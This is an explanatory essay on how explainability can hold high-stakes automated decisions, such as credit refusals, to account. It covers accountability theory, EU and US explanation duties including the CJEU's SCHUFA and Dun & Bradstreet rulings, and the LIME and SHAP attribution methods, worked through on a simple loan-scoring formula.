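# Explainability as a way of holding high-stakes automated decisions to account

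## What it means to hold an automated decision to account

Explainability is the degree to which people can understand why a machine-learning model produced a particular output. Such a model is a program that learns from past cases how to turn inputs (an applicant's income, a patient's test results) into an output such as a risk score. Banks, employers, welfare agencies, hospitals and criminal courts use these models to make decisions about people. The term "automated decision" covers both decisions where the organisation acts on the output directly and decisions where an official relies on it. Officials are usually involved when governments use these models, according to *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* (Busuioc, 2020).

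Many of these models are too complex for anyone to follow, and legislators have responded by creating rights to an explanation. They hope that a person who knows why she was refused can hold somebody to account for it. How much an explanation helps depends on what accountability requires.

### Accountability as a relationship

Much of the research on algorithmic systems uses a definition of accountability from Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration who was writing about the European Union. His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a regulator, a parliament or a single person. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum may question the actor and judge its conduct, and the actor may face consequences as a result.

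Bovens holds that the last element, the possibility of consequences, separates being held to account from merely handing out information, even if the forum never imposes any consequences. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because "sanctions" would leave out effective forums such as ombudsmen, who in many countries have no formal power to punish. The word also suggests that forums only find fault, when they often approve of what an actor did and may even reward it. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, finds the whole arrangement in clause 61 of Magna Carta. Twenty-five barons formed the forum, any four of them could take a complaint to the king, and the barons could use force if he gave no redress.

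Some writers on AI use the word more broadly than this, as nearly a synonym for moral justifiability (Lechterman, 2021, *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*), while others use it more narrowly, to mean only that someone can check whether an algorithm complies with existing legal standards. They also disagree about who the accountable party is. Luciano Floridi and J.W. Sanders, whom Lechterman discusses, think an artificial agent can itself be accountable because people can sanction it by modifying or deleting it, though that seems a weak sanction. *No One to Blame* (2026) argues the opposite, that an AI system has no concept of punishment and cannot learn from it, so an accountability process aimed at the system is incomplete from the start. Busuioc places accountability with the human actors, meaning the suppliers of a system and the public bodies that buy and use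 it. Her reading is the practical one for most automated decisions, because a court can fine a bank or order it to reconsider.

Even so, finding the right actor can be hard. A bank may have bought its model from one company and its data from another. Bovens calls this kind of difficulty the problem of many hands. Courts often avoid this problem by holding the whole organisation responsible, without first working out which employee did what. For an automated decision, the natural candidate is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system to decide, whether or not it built the system.

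The deployer also faces what Bovens calls "many eyes", meaning several forums that want different information and apply different standards. It can satisfy one and ignore another. Lechterman gives the example of the World Bank, which answers closely to the governments that authorise it and hardly at all to the people its decisions affect. Similarly, a bank using a credit model could easily keep its managers well informed and leave applicants uninformed. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) therefore adds the public to Bovens's pair as a third party, with courts often arbitrating when people dispute a harm.

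### High-stakes decisions

A bad film recommendation doesn't call for a hearing, and lawmakers have used different tests to identify the decisions that matter more. California's privacy rules for businesses go by subject area. A decision is "significant" if it provides or denies lending, housing, education, work or healthcare, as the law firm Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology* sets out. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) goes by the effect on the person, which must be legal or "similarly significant", but it defines neither term, as Mondaq's *Article 29 Working Party Publishes Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* points out.

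Severity also depends on what happens after a mistake. *HALF* (2025), a scheme for evaluating the fairness of language models by the harm they could do, considers whether that harm is easy to correct. A misdiagnosis may delay life-saving treatment, and a wrongful judgment may put someone in prison. *HALF* also notes that job seekers facing discrimination, mental health patients and people in legal proceedings often lack the resources to challenge a biased decision. So a decision is high-stakes roughly to the extent that it determines something a person cannot easily do without and is hard for that person to reverse or escape. The boundary is not sharp, because low-stakes decisions can also add up to systemic bias, as *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) notes.

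### A refused loan

Suppose a lender gives each applicant a score

S = 2I − 5D + Y

where I is yearly income in tens of thousands of euros, D is the debt-to-income ratio and Y is the number of years in the current job. The lender approves the loan when S is at least 5. One applicant earns €30,000 a year, has a debt-to-income ratio of 0.6 and started her job a year ago. Her score is 6 − 3 + 1 = 4, and the lender refuses her. The example is invented and far simpler than many real credit models, but anyone can check the arithmetic, and it is enough to separate three ideas that people often run together.

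Transparency means disclosing how the model works. If the lender publishes the formula and the threshold of 5, it is completely transparent about the model. An explanation is narrower. It describes, in terms people can understand, how the inputs in one case led to the refusal. A justification shows that the refusal was right.

An applicant who has the formula can work out the explanation herself if there are three inputs, but not if the system is a large model. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) points out that the functions in such systems may contain millions of interdependent values. Publishing them all would not help her understand the decision. Lechterman recalls that when the website Reddit released code for its content moderation algorithm, prominent computer scientists could not agree on how to interpret it. Even a disclosure that everybody understands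 falls short of accountability in Bovens's sense, because no particular forum has to examine it.

An automated decision can also be explained without making the model transparent. In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) compare the flow of bits through a model to the flow of signals through a person's neurons. Courts obtain explanations from people without tracing those signals. Similarly, an investigator can change one input to a lender's model, rerun the model and see whether the decision changes, while the lender keeps the internals secret.

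The loan formula shows the applicant exactly why she scored 4, but it does not justify the score. She still has no reason to accept that debt should carry a weight of 5, or that one year in a job makes her a worse risk than two. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, Górski (2026) uses credit scoring as his test case and borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone reached a conclusion and how they can defend it. He argues that consumers need the defence, and that a lender supplying only technical output complies with the law in form but gives the borrower little she can use.

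Scholars disagree on how explanation and justification relate. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) treats an explanation as one part of a justification. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Miller says a justification states why a decision is good and need not describe how it was reached. Miller's usage is probably safer for automated decisions, because a lender could defend a refusal with excellent reasons that played no part in the calculation. Bovens's actor must give the forum both, so even a perfect explanation of a model would meet only part of that obligation.

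### When an explanation is due, and what it should contain

The most useful account of where explanation fits is still the 2017 paper by Doshi-Velez and colleagues, which came out of more than a dozen meetings of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists at Harvard. They begin with what an explanation should contain. It should let an observer work out how far a given input influenced or determined the output, so it should help answer at least one of three questions.

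1. What were the main factors in the decision? For the refused applicant, debt took three points off her score, and her short time in the job added only one.
2. Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision? With a debt ratio of 0.4 she would have scored 5, and the lender would have approved the loan.
3. Why did two similar-looking cases get different decisions, or two different-looking cases the same one? A colleague with the same income and debts but two years in the job scores 5 and gets the money.

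The second question is awkward even in this tiny model, because an extra €5,000 of income would also have brought her to 5, and so would another year in the job. All three inputs were decisive, so "the reason" for her refusal is partly a matter of choice.

Explanations also take time and effort, so people do not demand them for everything. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* gives the example of a newly qualified doctor, who has to explain decisions to senior colleagues, while an experienced one mostly does not, because the risk of error has fallen and the doctor's time has become more valuable. The paper identifies three conditions under which societies think someone owes an explanation. First, the decision must have affected somebody else. An investor who loses a client's money may have to explain his strategy, but one who loses only his own does not. Second, there must be some value in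 knowing whether the decision was mistaken, normally because someone can compensate the injured person or decide better next time. Third, there must be some reason to suspect an error.

A decision can raise suspicion because of its inputs, as when a lender never looked at the applicant's credit report or had access to information it should not use. The outcome can also raise suspicion, as when two apparently identical people get different answers. So can the setting, when a powerful decision-maker stands to gain from making decisions that are bad for others.

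The loan easily meets the first two conditions. The third, suspicion of error, is harder to meet because a bare refusal gives the applicant no sign that anything went wrong. Suppose the lender recorded her debt ratio as 0.6 when it was 0.4, which entitled her to the loan. She would learn of the mistake only by seeing the inputs, and those would come with the explanation she has no grounds to demand. Doshi-Velez and colleagues soften the condition somewhat by treating all three factors as matters of degree, with none decisive alone. A serious injury that someone could clearly put right then calls for less evidence of wrongdoing. A statutory right to an explanation can avoid the problem by not requiring suspicion.

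### Three tools of accountability

Explanation is one of three tools the paper considers. The second is empirical evidence, which measures how a system performs overall. An aircraft landing system may be shown to be safe because it has fewer safety incidents than human pilots, without anyone explaining a single landing. Some kinds of discrimination show up only in these overall measurements, but the measurements cannot settle who was to blame for a particular decision. The third tool is a theoretical guarantee, a mathematical proof that a system has a stated property. People trust encryption on these grounds, and a designer may be able to prove that voting software follows an agreed counting procedure.

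The authors assign contexts to each tool as follows.

| Tool | Well suited to | Poorly suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical guarantees | Problems where people can fully formalise both the problem and the solution (the "gold standard" for such cases) | Anything people cannot formalise sufficiently, which is most cases |
| Statistical evidence | Problems with fully formalised outcomes and a strict-liability approach; problems where it is acceptable to wait for some bad outcomes and measure them | Situations where nobody can fully formalise the objective in advance |
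| Explanation | Incompletely specified problems, with unclear objectives and possibly erroneous inputs | Situations in which other forms of accountability are not possible |

Strict liability means that whoever caused an injury must pay for it, whether or not they acted wrongly. Because their reasons do not matter, strict liability is paired with statistical evidence.

The bottom right entry is odd, because elsewhere the authors expect nearly the reverse, that for some hard-to-formalise problems explanation "might be the only available tool". They may have meant that explanation is too weak to suffice on its own, but they do not say so.

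Lending fits more than one row of the table. Statistics suit the question of whether borrowers repay, because a lender can wait and count defaults. A proof could establish that the software approves everyone who scores 5 or more and nobody else. Neither statistics nor a proof would reveal that someone had typed in the wrong debt ratio, and the paper recommends explanation for faulty inputs of this sort. It also suggests that society might reasonably accept a slightly less accurate loan system if that made it possible to verify that the system does not discriminate. This is more a value judgement than a finding, and the paper acknowledges that there is little data on the burden of providing explanations.

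### What each forum would ask about the loan

*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) distinguishes four purposes of an explanation: to identify what influenced the outcome, to justify the standard applied, to show how someone could correct or review the result, and to name who approved the judgement and who supervises it. An explanation may serve one purpose without serving the others. The people with an interest in the refused loan would weigh these purposes differently.

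- The applicant would want to know which facts about her the lender used, and whether they were correct. She would ask what she could change before applying again, and whether any human being can reconsider the refusal. Mittelstadt and colleagues add a question that the formula alone cannot answer for her: "Am I being treated fairly?"
- A court would ask whether this refusal was lawful. It would need evidence that the lender really applied the stated formula to her true figures, and it would need to know who answers for the result. It would also ask whether a forbidden characteristic had got in by a side door. Sex and age appear nowhere in the formula, but years in the current job might partly stand in for either, and Doshi-Velez and colleagues warn that leaving a protected characteristic out of a model does not stop the model from using a proxy for it.
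- A regulator would care less about her than about everyone who applied. How many people scoring 4 would have repaid? Does the lender wrongly refuse one group more often than another? Who chose the weights and the threshold, on what evidence, and does anyone check that they still work? Her file contains almost none of this, however well the lender explains it.

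## What the law requires decision-makers to explain

The explanation the refused applicant can demand depends on where she lives, who calculated her score and whether a person had any real part in the refusal. In the European Union she can rely on the GDPR, a newer consumer credit directive and possibly the AI Act. In the United States a credit law from the 1970s entitles her to specific reasons for the refusal, whether the lender used a model or a loan officer to decide.

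### The dispute over the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

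The word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, a paragraph of the preamble, and not in Article 22 itself. The recital lists "an explanation of the decision reached" among the safeguards people should have. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital creates no duty by itself. The closest binding text is in Articles 13, 14 and 15, which require an organisation to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a decision covered by Article 22, along with the decision's significance and likely consequences. Under Articles 13 and 14, the organisation must provide this information when it obtains people's data, and Article 15(1)(h) lets a person ask for it.

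Scholars argued about these words for two years before the GDPR began to apply in May 2018. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote in 2016 that the regulation would in effect create a "right to explanation". Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017). They pointed out that legislators had considered putting an explanation into the binding text but left it in the recital. They also argued that "envisaged consequences" refers to the future, so Articles 13 to 15 cover how a system works in general, not why it refused a particular person.

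Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles disagreed in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017), arguing that information is "meaningful" only if it helps a person use her other rights, such as the right to contest a decision. They also doubted that anyone could separate the system from the decision so neatly, because somebody who fully understands a model and knows the inputs can work out the result. This is plainly true in the loan example. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled the matter only in 2025, and it first had to decide who was making the decision.

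### Who makes the decision when a bank buys a score

A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms. It would not tell her which elements went into the calculation or how much each counted, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection authority in Hesse took SCHUFA's side, and OQ went to court.

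SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the bank made the decision. This would have left the applicant with nobody to ask for an explanation, because the bank could say that it did not know how the agency had calculated the score. The CJEU rejected the argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It held that where a lender "draws strongly" on a score, the agency that calculates it is already making an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. The German court had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The agency therefore needs one of the article's three exceptions, and it must give the person information about the logic behind the score.

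The CJEU also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the person invokes it. An organisation therefore has to check whether it is allowed to automate a decision, even if nobody objects.

The judgment does not define "strongly". A lender that refuses nearly everyone with a low score is covered, but one that overrides the score in, say, a third of cases might not be. The GDPR right therefore depends on how closely the lender follows the score, which is hard for the applicant to find out. The judgment also means that the organisation that owes the explanation isn't always the deployer, since in this case it was the supplier of the score.

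### What the explanation must contain

In the second case, a mobile operator in Austria refused a customer, CK, a phone contract worth €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her creditworthiness automatically and found it insufficient. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency appealed, citing trade secrecy, and lost in October 2019. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The Austrian court considered this far too little for her to understand her score.

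Dun & Bradstreet then provided nothing more, and the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling because it thought the agency had already done enough. CK sued again. The next court noticed that the information she had received showed very good credit standing, although the actual assessment had cost her the contract. It appointed an expert, who drew up a list of what the agency should disclose:

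- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value she had received for each factor
- the exact ranges within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted a list of scores the agency had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after it scored CK, so that she could check whether the explanation was accurate.

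In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU did not adopt this list. It started from the word "meaningful", whose equivalents differ between the language versions of the GDPR. The Dutch word is closer to "useful" and the Romanian to "relevant", while the Spanish emphasises importance. The court decided that all these senses apply together. For "logic", it drew on the Czech and Polish versions, which translate roughly as "procedure" and "principles". It then considered the purpose of the right, which is to let people express a view on the decision and contest it. People cannot do this properly without understanding the reasons for the decision, so Article 15(1)(h) gives them "a genuine right to an explanation". This reading is very close to what Selbst and Powles had argued eight years earlier.

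The explanation must describe, in a concise and intelligible form, the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result. The word "actually" rules out a plausible account of how such scores usually work. The right also covers the result of the individual decision. Górski recounts that, before this judgment, an Amsterdam appeal court and Austria's Federal Administrative Court had been satisfied with the weights a system used across all cases. Disclosing those weights is probably no longer enough.

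An explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither handing over the algorithm nor describing every step in detail is enough. A model's complexity does not excuse an organisation from explaining it. Under the judgment, the person must be able to understand which of her data the organisation used. The court's press release, CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used", which is more demanding. The press release is not binding, but the difference is probably small, because an organisation can hardly explain a procedure for using data without some account of how it uses them.

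The judges suggested that the Austrian court "could, inter alia, find" it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. For the refused loan, the lender might name its three inputs and add that a debt ratio of 0.4 would have been low enough. This is a counterfactual explanation, although the judgment does not use that term. The national court may accept this form of explanation, but the judgment does not oblige a company to use it or prevent a court from requiring more.

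CK also had good reason to think the explanation was false. The referring court worried that the right would be useless if companies could give incorrect information without anyone being able to check. The CJEU requires Dun & Bradstreet to explain why the result it gave CK differed from the actual assessment, if the Austrian court confirms that it did. CK can also check her input data under the general right of access in Article 15. Inaccurate explanations break the law, but the judges did not give CK the comparison scores that would have let her test hers, so a person who receives an inaccurate explanation may still have no way of finding out.

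### Trade secrets

Both agencies had relied on trade secrecy. Dun & Bradstreet could also point to an Austrian statute that generally denied people access to their data when access would compromise a business secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because the interests must be weighed in each case.

Under the judgment, a company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court. That body weighs the company's interests against those of the person seeking the explanation and decides how much that person may see. The GDPR states that concern for trade secrets should not lead to a refusal to provide any information.

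This takes the decision away from the company, which is a large change from OQ's experience, but people may still not see the formula. In earlier cases, according to Górski, national courts generally let companies keep source code and exact parameters secret if they described the categories of data and the main factors. The courts did not require companies to disclose enough for people to recalculate their own scores. An authority that follows the new procedure could easily reach the same compromise. The procedure also helps only people who pursue the matter, which can take years. CK won a final judgment in 2019 and was still trying to have it enforced in 2025.

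### A proposal to rewrite Article 22

All of this depends on Article 22, which the European Commission proposed to change in November 2025 as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, objected that the change would move Article 22 away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. The member states also seem to have had doubts. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) noted that the first compromise text in the Council, where national governments negotiate, no longer contained the amendment.

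The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026. Negotiations with the European Parliament come next, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, and the proposal could still change in either direction. For now, Article 22 is unchanged, and the CJEU's interpretation of it still applies.

### A separate right for borrowers

Since 20 November 2026, Article 18(8) of the EU's Consumer Credit Directive has given consumers a more specific right. When a lender's assessment of creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing, its significance and its effects on the decision. The consumer can also give their own point of view and ask the lender to review both the assessment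 and the decision.

This duty is much easier to trigger than the one in the GDPR. Górski points out that automated processing only has to be "involved", so an applicant need not show that a machine decided alone or that the lender drew strongly on a score. The duty also falls on the lender even if somebody else calculated the score. A bank that buys scores will therefore have to get enough information from its supplier to explain them. The CJEU noted in the SCHUFA case that banks generally don't have this information.

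The same article also limits what lenders may consider. An assessment has to use relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The borrower can compare the explanation with this rule. If she learns that the lender scored her social contacts, she can argue that the lender broke it.

Because this is a directive, it applies to lenders through national laws, which may differ in detail. It has also applied for only two weeks, so no court has had time to decide how much "logic" a lender must reveal. Górski lists possible readings, from requiring only a notice that the lender used AI to requiring the complete formulas. The GDPR uses nearly the same terms, so the Dun & Bradstreet standard is a court's obvious starting point.

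### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU AI Act's *Article 86* covers a wider range of decisions. A deployer that bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system owes the affected person an explanation. The system must be of a kind listed in Annex III, which includes systems for hiring, education, law enforcement, migration and access to essential services. Systems that help run critical infrastructure are exempt. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. This last condition is unusual because it depends partly on what the affected person thinks.

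Article 86 of the EU AI Act entitles an affected person to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role the system played in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This is less specific than the GDPR standard, but it doesn't require the decision to be fully automated. If a recruiter reads a model's ranking, thinks it over and rejects a candidate, the GDPR right may not apply, but Article 86 could.

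The right applies, however, only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide it. Górski concludes that it does not apply to credit scoring, since the Consumer Credit Directive has its own right to an explanation. This is mostly convincing, but the words "only to the extent" could still let the right cover a refusal that had little to do with creditworthiness, such as one based on suspected fraud.

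Article 86 appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, the date the Act originally set for most of its provisions, including the rules on high-risk systems. Regulation 2026/1744, known as the AI Omnibus, was published in the EU's Official Journal nine days before that date and postponed some of these provisions. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Act as a whole became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III will apply to Annex III systems only from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the postponement of those three sections does not cover it.

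But the postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk, and Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems. A deployer could argue that no system has that legal status until December 2027, so nobody can claim the right before then. An affected person could answer that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", that the list already exists, and that legislators could have said so if they wanted to delay the right. The second reading gives Article 86 some effect in the meantime, which courts usually prefer, but the first gives more weight to the word "high-risk". The question will stay open until a court rules, and the postponed rules may well apply by then.

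Even on the reading that favours the affected person, the right currently lacks the support of two obligations in the postponed sections. Article 13 requires the company that builds a system to give deployers what they need to interpret its output, and Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people that they are subject to such a system. Without these obligations, a rejected candidate might have a right to an explanation but no right to be told that a model was involved, and the employer might not know how to explain it.

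### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American law has no general right to an explanation, but it has long had one for credit decisions. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle applicants to a statement of reasons when a creditor takes "adverse action", such as refusing a loan, closing an account or making its terms worse. The creditor normally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant. It can either include the reasons in that notice or tell the applicant that she may ask for them.

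Regulation B requires a creditor to give specific reasons, and they must be the principal ones. A creditor may not say only that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score, so "Your score was 4 and we require 5" would break the rule. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe factors the creditor actually considered. Giving more than four is considered unlikely to help, and the creditor need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The applicant in the example might receive a single line, "length of employment". An EU lender would have to tell her much more, but under Regulation B she would get the reason automatically or on a simple request, whether or not any model was involved.

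The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for the rule, has applied it to machine learning in two circulars. Circular 2022-03 states that a creditor may not use a complex algorithm if it then cannot give specific and accurate reasons for refusing someone. Circular 2023-03 warns creditors against picking the closest reason on the bureau's sample list when the true one isn't there. For example, if a model penalised somebody for where she shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

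Circulars explain how the bureau interprets existing law and create no duties of their own. The bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, but withdrawing guidance does not change the statute or Regulation B. A creditor would still have to give specific and accurate reasons if both circulars were withdrawn, although it might worry less about enforcement.

Colorado is one of two states that have written broader rules. Its AI law, as enacted in 2024, covers high-risk systems in areas such as employment, housing, insurance and lending. After an adverse decision, the deployer must state the principal reasons, how and to what degree the system contributed, and what kinds of data it processed and where they came from. The person can correct wrong data and appeal, to a human reviewer where that is technically feasible. This is one of the most detailed lists in any statute. But legislators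 tried to rewrite the law in 2025, failed to agree, and moved its start from February to June 2026 to give themselves another session, so the 2024 text shows what they first wanted but may not match what deployers must do.

California's privacy regulations took effect in January 2026, and businesses that already use automated decision systems have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on them. Those rules apply when a business uses technology to replace, or substantially replace, human judgement in a significant decision. The person affected can then ask what the business used the technology for, what logic it follows and how the business used its output in her case. The business can withhold trade secrets and, unlike in the EU, no regulator first checks whether they are genuine. Human involvement exempts a system only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, reviews it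 and has the authority to change the decision. The rules may matter little to borrowers, because California's privacy statute exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law already covers.

### Whether the law specifies a method

| Duty | Who owes it | Does a human decision count? | What must be explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The organisation making the automated decision, which may be a scoring agency | Only if it draws strongly on an automated score | The procedure and principles actually applied |
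| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The lender | Yes, if automated processing was involved | The assessment, with the logic, risks, significance and effects of the processing |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer | Yes, if based on the system's output | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| ECOA and Regulation B | The creditor | Yes, always | The specific principal reasons |
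| California regulations | The business using the system | Only if human involvement is superficial | The logic and how the business used the output |

None of these duties prescribes a technique for producing an explanation. According to *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026), legal requirements typically address an explanation's content and call for reasonable clarity, but let the organisation choose how to present it.

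The commentary to Regulation B comes closest to prescribing a method for choosing the principal reasons for a decision made with a scoring system. It describes two acceptable methods and allows any other that produces substantially similar results. The creditor can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. The principal reasons are the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below the average.

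The choice of comparison group changes the main reason even in the three-input loan model, where the applicant received 6 points for income, −3 for debt and 1 for time in her job. Suppose that applicants who only just passed averaged 6, −4 and 3. Compared with them, she is level on income, one point better on debt and two points worse on time in her job, so the reason is her short time in the job. Suppose also that all applicants averaged 8, −2 and 2. Compared with them, she is two points worse on income and one point worse on each of the others, so the main reason is her income. Both answers are accurate and lawful, but neither puts debt first, although it was the only input that took points off her score.

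*How Should AI Decisions Be Explained* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) examines what several fields of European law, including data protection, product liability and the duties of company directors, would require of an explanation method. It finds that each field calls for different properties and that existing methods do not fully satisfy any of them. The methods are weakest on correctness, meaning whether the explanation matches the model, and on estimating how confident anyone can be in the explanation. Correctness is the most important part of the standard for a company to meet, because the words "actually applied" require it.

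*The explanation dialogues* (2025) asked legal experts about explanations of a credit decision. It treated an explanation as lawful only if people can understand it, because otherwise they cannot use the rights that depend on it. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information, and most borrowers would probably struggle more.

Górski goes much further, calling technical explanations a "regulatory fiction" that complies with the law in form only. He thinks methods that assign weights to inputs serve developers, and in his earlier studies lawyers could make little sense of the results. He wants lenders to provide a justification instead, with the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual rules, and an argument from them to the decision. He reads the Consumer Credit Directive as already requiring this, because it mentions the significance and effects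 of the processing as well as its logic.

The Dun & Bradstreet judgment answers part of Górski's complaint. A lender that sends a consumer a table of weights she cannot follow is not complying even in form, because the CJEU has said that an unintelligible explanation does not count as an explanation. The problem therefore lies more in enforcement than in what the law says. The judgment also complicates Górski's suggestion that language models could write the justifications, with a layer of logical rules to keep them accurate. He acknowledges that such models can produce convincing falsehoods. A well-argued letter would fail the European standard if it did not reflect the procedure actually applied, and the American standard if it named factors the lender never scored.

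He is more convincing about what the current duties leave out, because none of the explanation duties in the table clearly requires a lender to show that its weights are right.

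## How explanations of a model's decisions are produced

Because the law doesn't specify a method, a lender that has to explain a refusal must choose one. It can estimate how much each input contributed to the score, or it can look for a change in the inputs that would have reversed the decision. Both produce a post-hoc explanation, which is computed after the decision with a separate method because nobody can read the model itself. The lender can instead use an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow from the inputs to the output.

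The loan formula needs no post-hoc explanation, but it is a good place to try these methods out.

### Fitting a simple model around one case

A feature attribution gives each input a number for how much it contributed to the model's output. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced one of the best-known methods, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which works on any model that someone can run.

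1. Make several thousand variations of the applicant's record by changing her inputs at random.
2. Run the lender's model on each variation and record the output.
3. Give each variation a weight, which is high if it closely resembles her real record and low if it does not.
4. Fit a simple model, normally a weighted sum of a few inputs, that reproduces the recorded outputs as closely as possible. Errors on heavily weighted variations count for more.

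In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where f is the lender's model, z is a variation, and π(z) = exp(−d²/σ²) is the weight of a variation at distance d from her record. The term Ω(g) penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues use it simply to limit how many inputs the explanation may mention.

On the loan formula, LIME would return weights of 2 for income, −5 for debt and 1 for years in the job, because the formula has the same weights everywhere, which is not true of most complex models. Suppose the lender adds a rule that takes 2 points off anyone who has a debt ratio above 0.5 and less than two years in the job, which lowers her score from 4 to 2. If σ is small, nearly all the variations that count also get the penalty, so LIME still gives debt a weight of about −5. If σ is larger, the variations that count include people with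 a debt ratio of 0.4, who don't get the penalty, so debt looks more important. Both results describe the model fairly, but the second covers a wider range around her record.

Mittelstadt and colleagues compare such approximations to Newtonian physics, which is good enough for everyday engineering but breaks down at very large and very small scales. An approximation can mislead anyone who doesn't know where it stops working, and a refused applicant has no way of knowing that. Two runs on the same applicant may also give different weights because of the random sampling, which *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies as a source of uncertainty.

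Developers can still learn a lot from LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues tested it on a model that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism, with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The accuracy figure didn't reveal this problem, presumably because the test posts had the same pattern.

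A more basic problem for the applicant is that the weights depend on the units. Debt appears to matter most, at −5, only because the formula measures it as a ratio. If the lender recorded her debt as 60% instead of 0.6, the weight would be −0.05 and debt would appear to matter least. To say how many points her debt took off her score, the lender has to compare it with some other level of debt.

### Dividing the score between the inputs

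Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff between players who earned it together. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) used them to divide a model's output between its inputs, in a method called SHAP. The calculation starts from a reference case and replaces its values with the applicant's, one at a time. Each input's contribution is the change in the score when its value is replaced.

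Suppose the average applicant earns €40,000, has a debt ratio of 0.4 and has spent 2.5 years in the job, for a score of 8.5. Compared with that, the refused applicant loses 2 points for income, 1.5 for time in the job and 1 for debt, which brings her down to 4. When a formula only adds up its weighted inputs, each input's contribution is its weight times the difference between her value and the average applicant's. The commentary to Regulation B describes essentially the same subtraction.

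The order of the steps matters once the lender adds its penalty for high debt combined with a new job. If her debt goes in first, it lowers the score by only 1 point, because the reference applicant's 2.5 years in the job still prevent the penalty. Her time in the job then lowers it by 3.5. If her time in the job goes in first, it lowers the score by 1.5, and her debt then lowers it by 3. Each factor's Shapley value is its average effect over all possible orders, which is −2 for debt, −2.5 for time in the job and −2 for income. These add up to −6.5, the difference between 8.5 and her new score of 2.

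The general formula for the contribution of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(T ∪ {i}) − f(T) ]

The sum runs over every set T of inputs that leaves out i, and n is the total number of inputs. In this simple version, f(T) is the output when the inputs in T have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference values. The fraction is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in T come before i.

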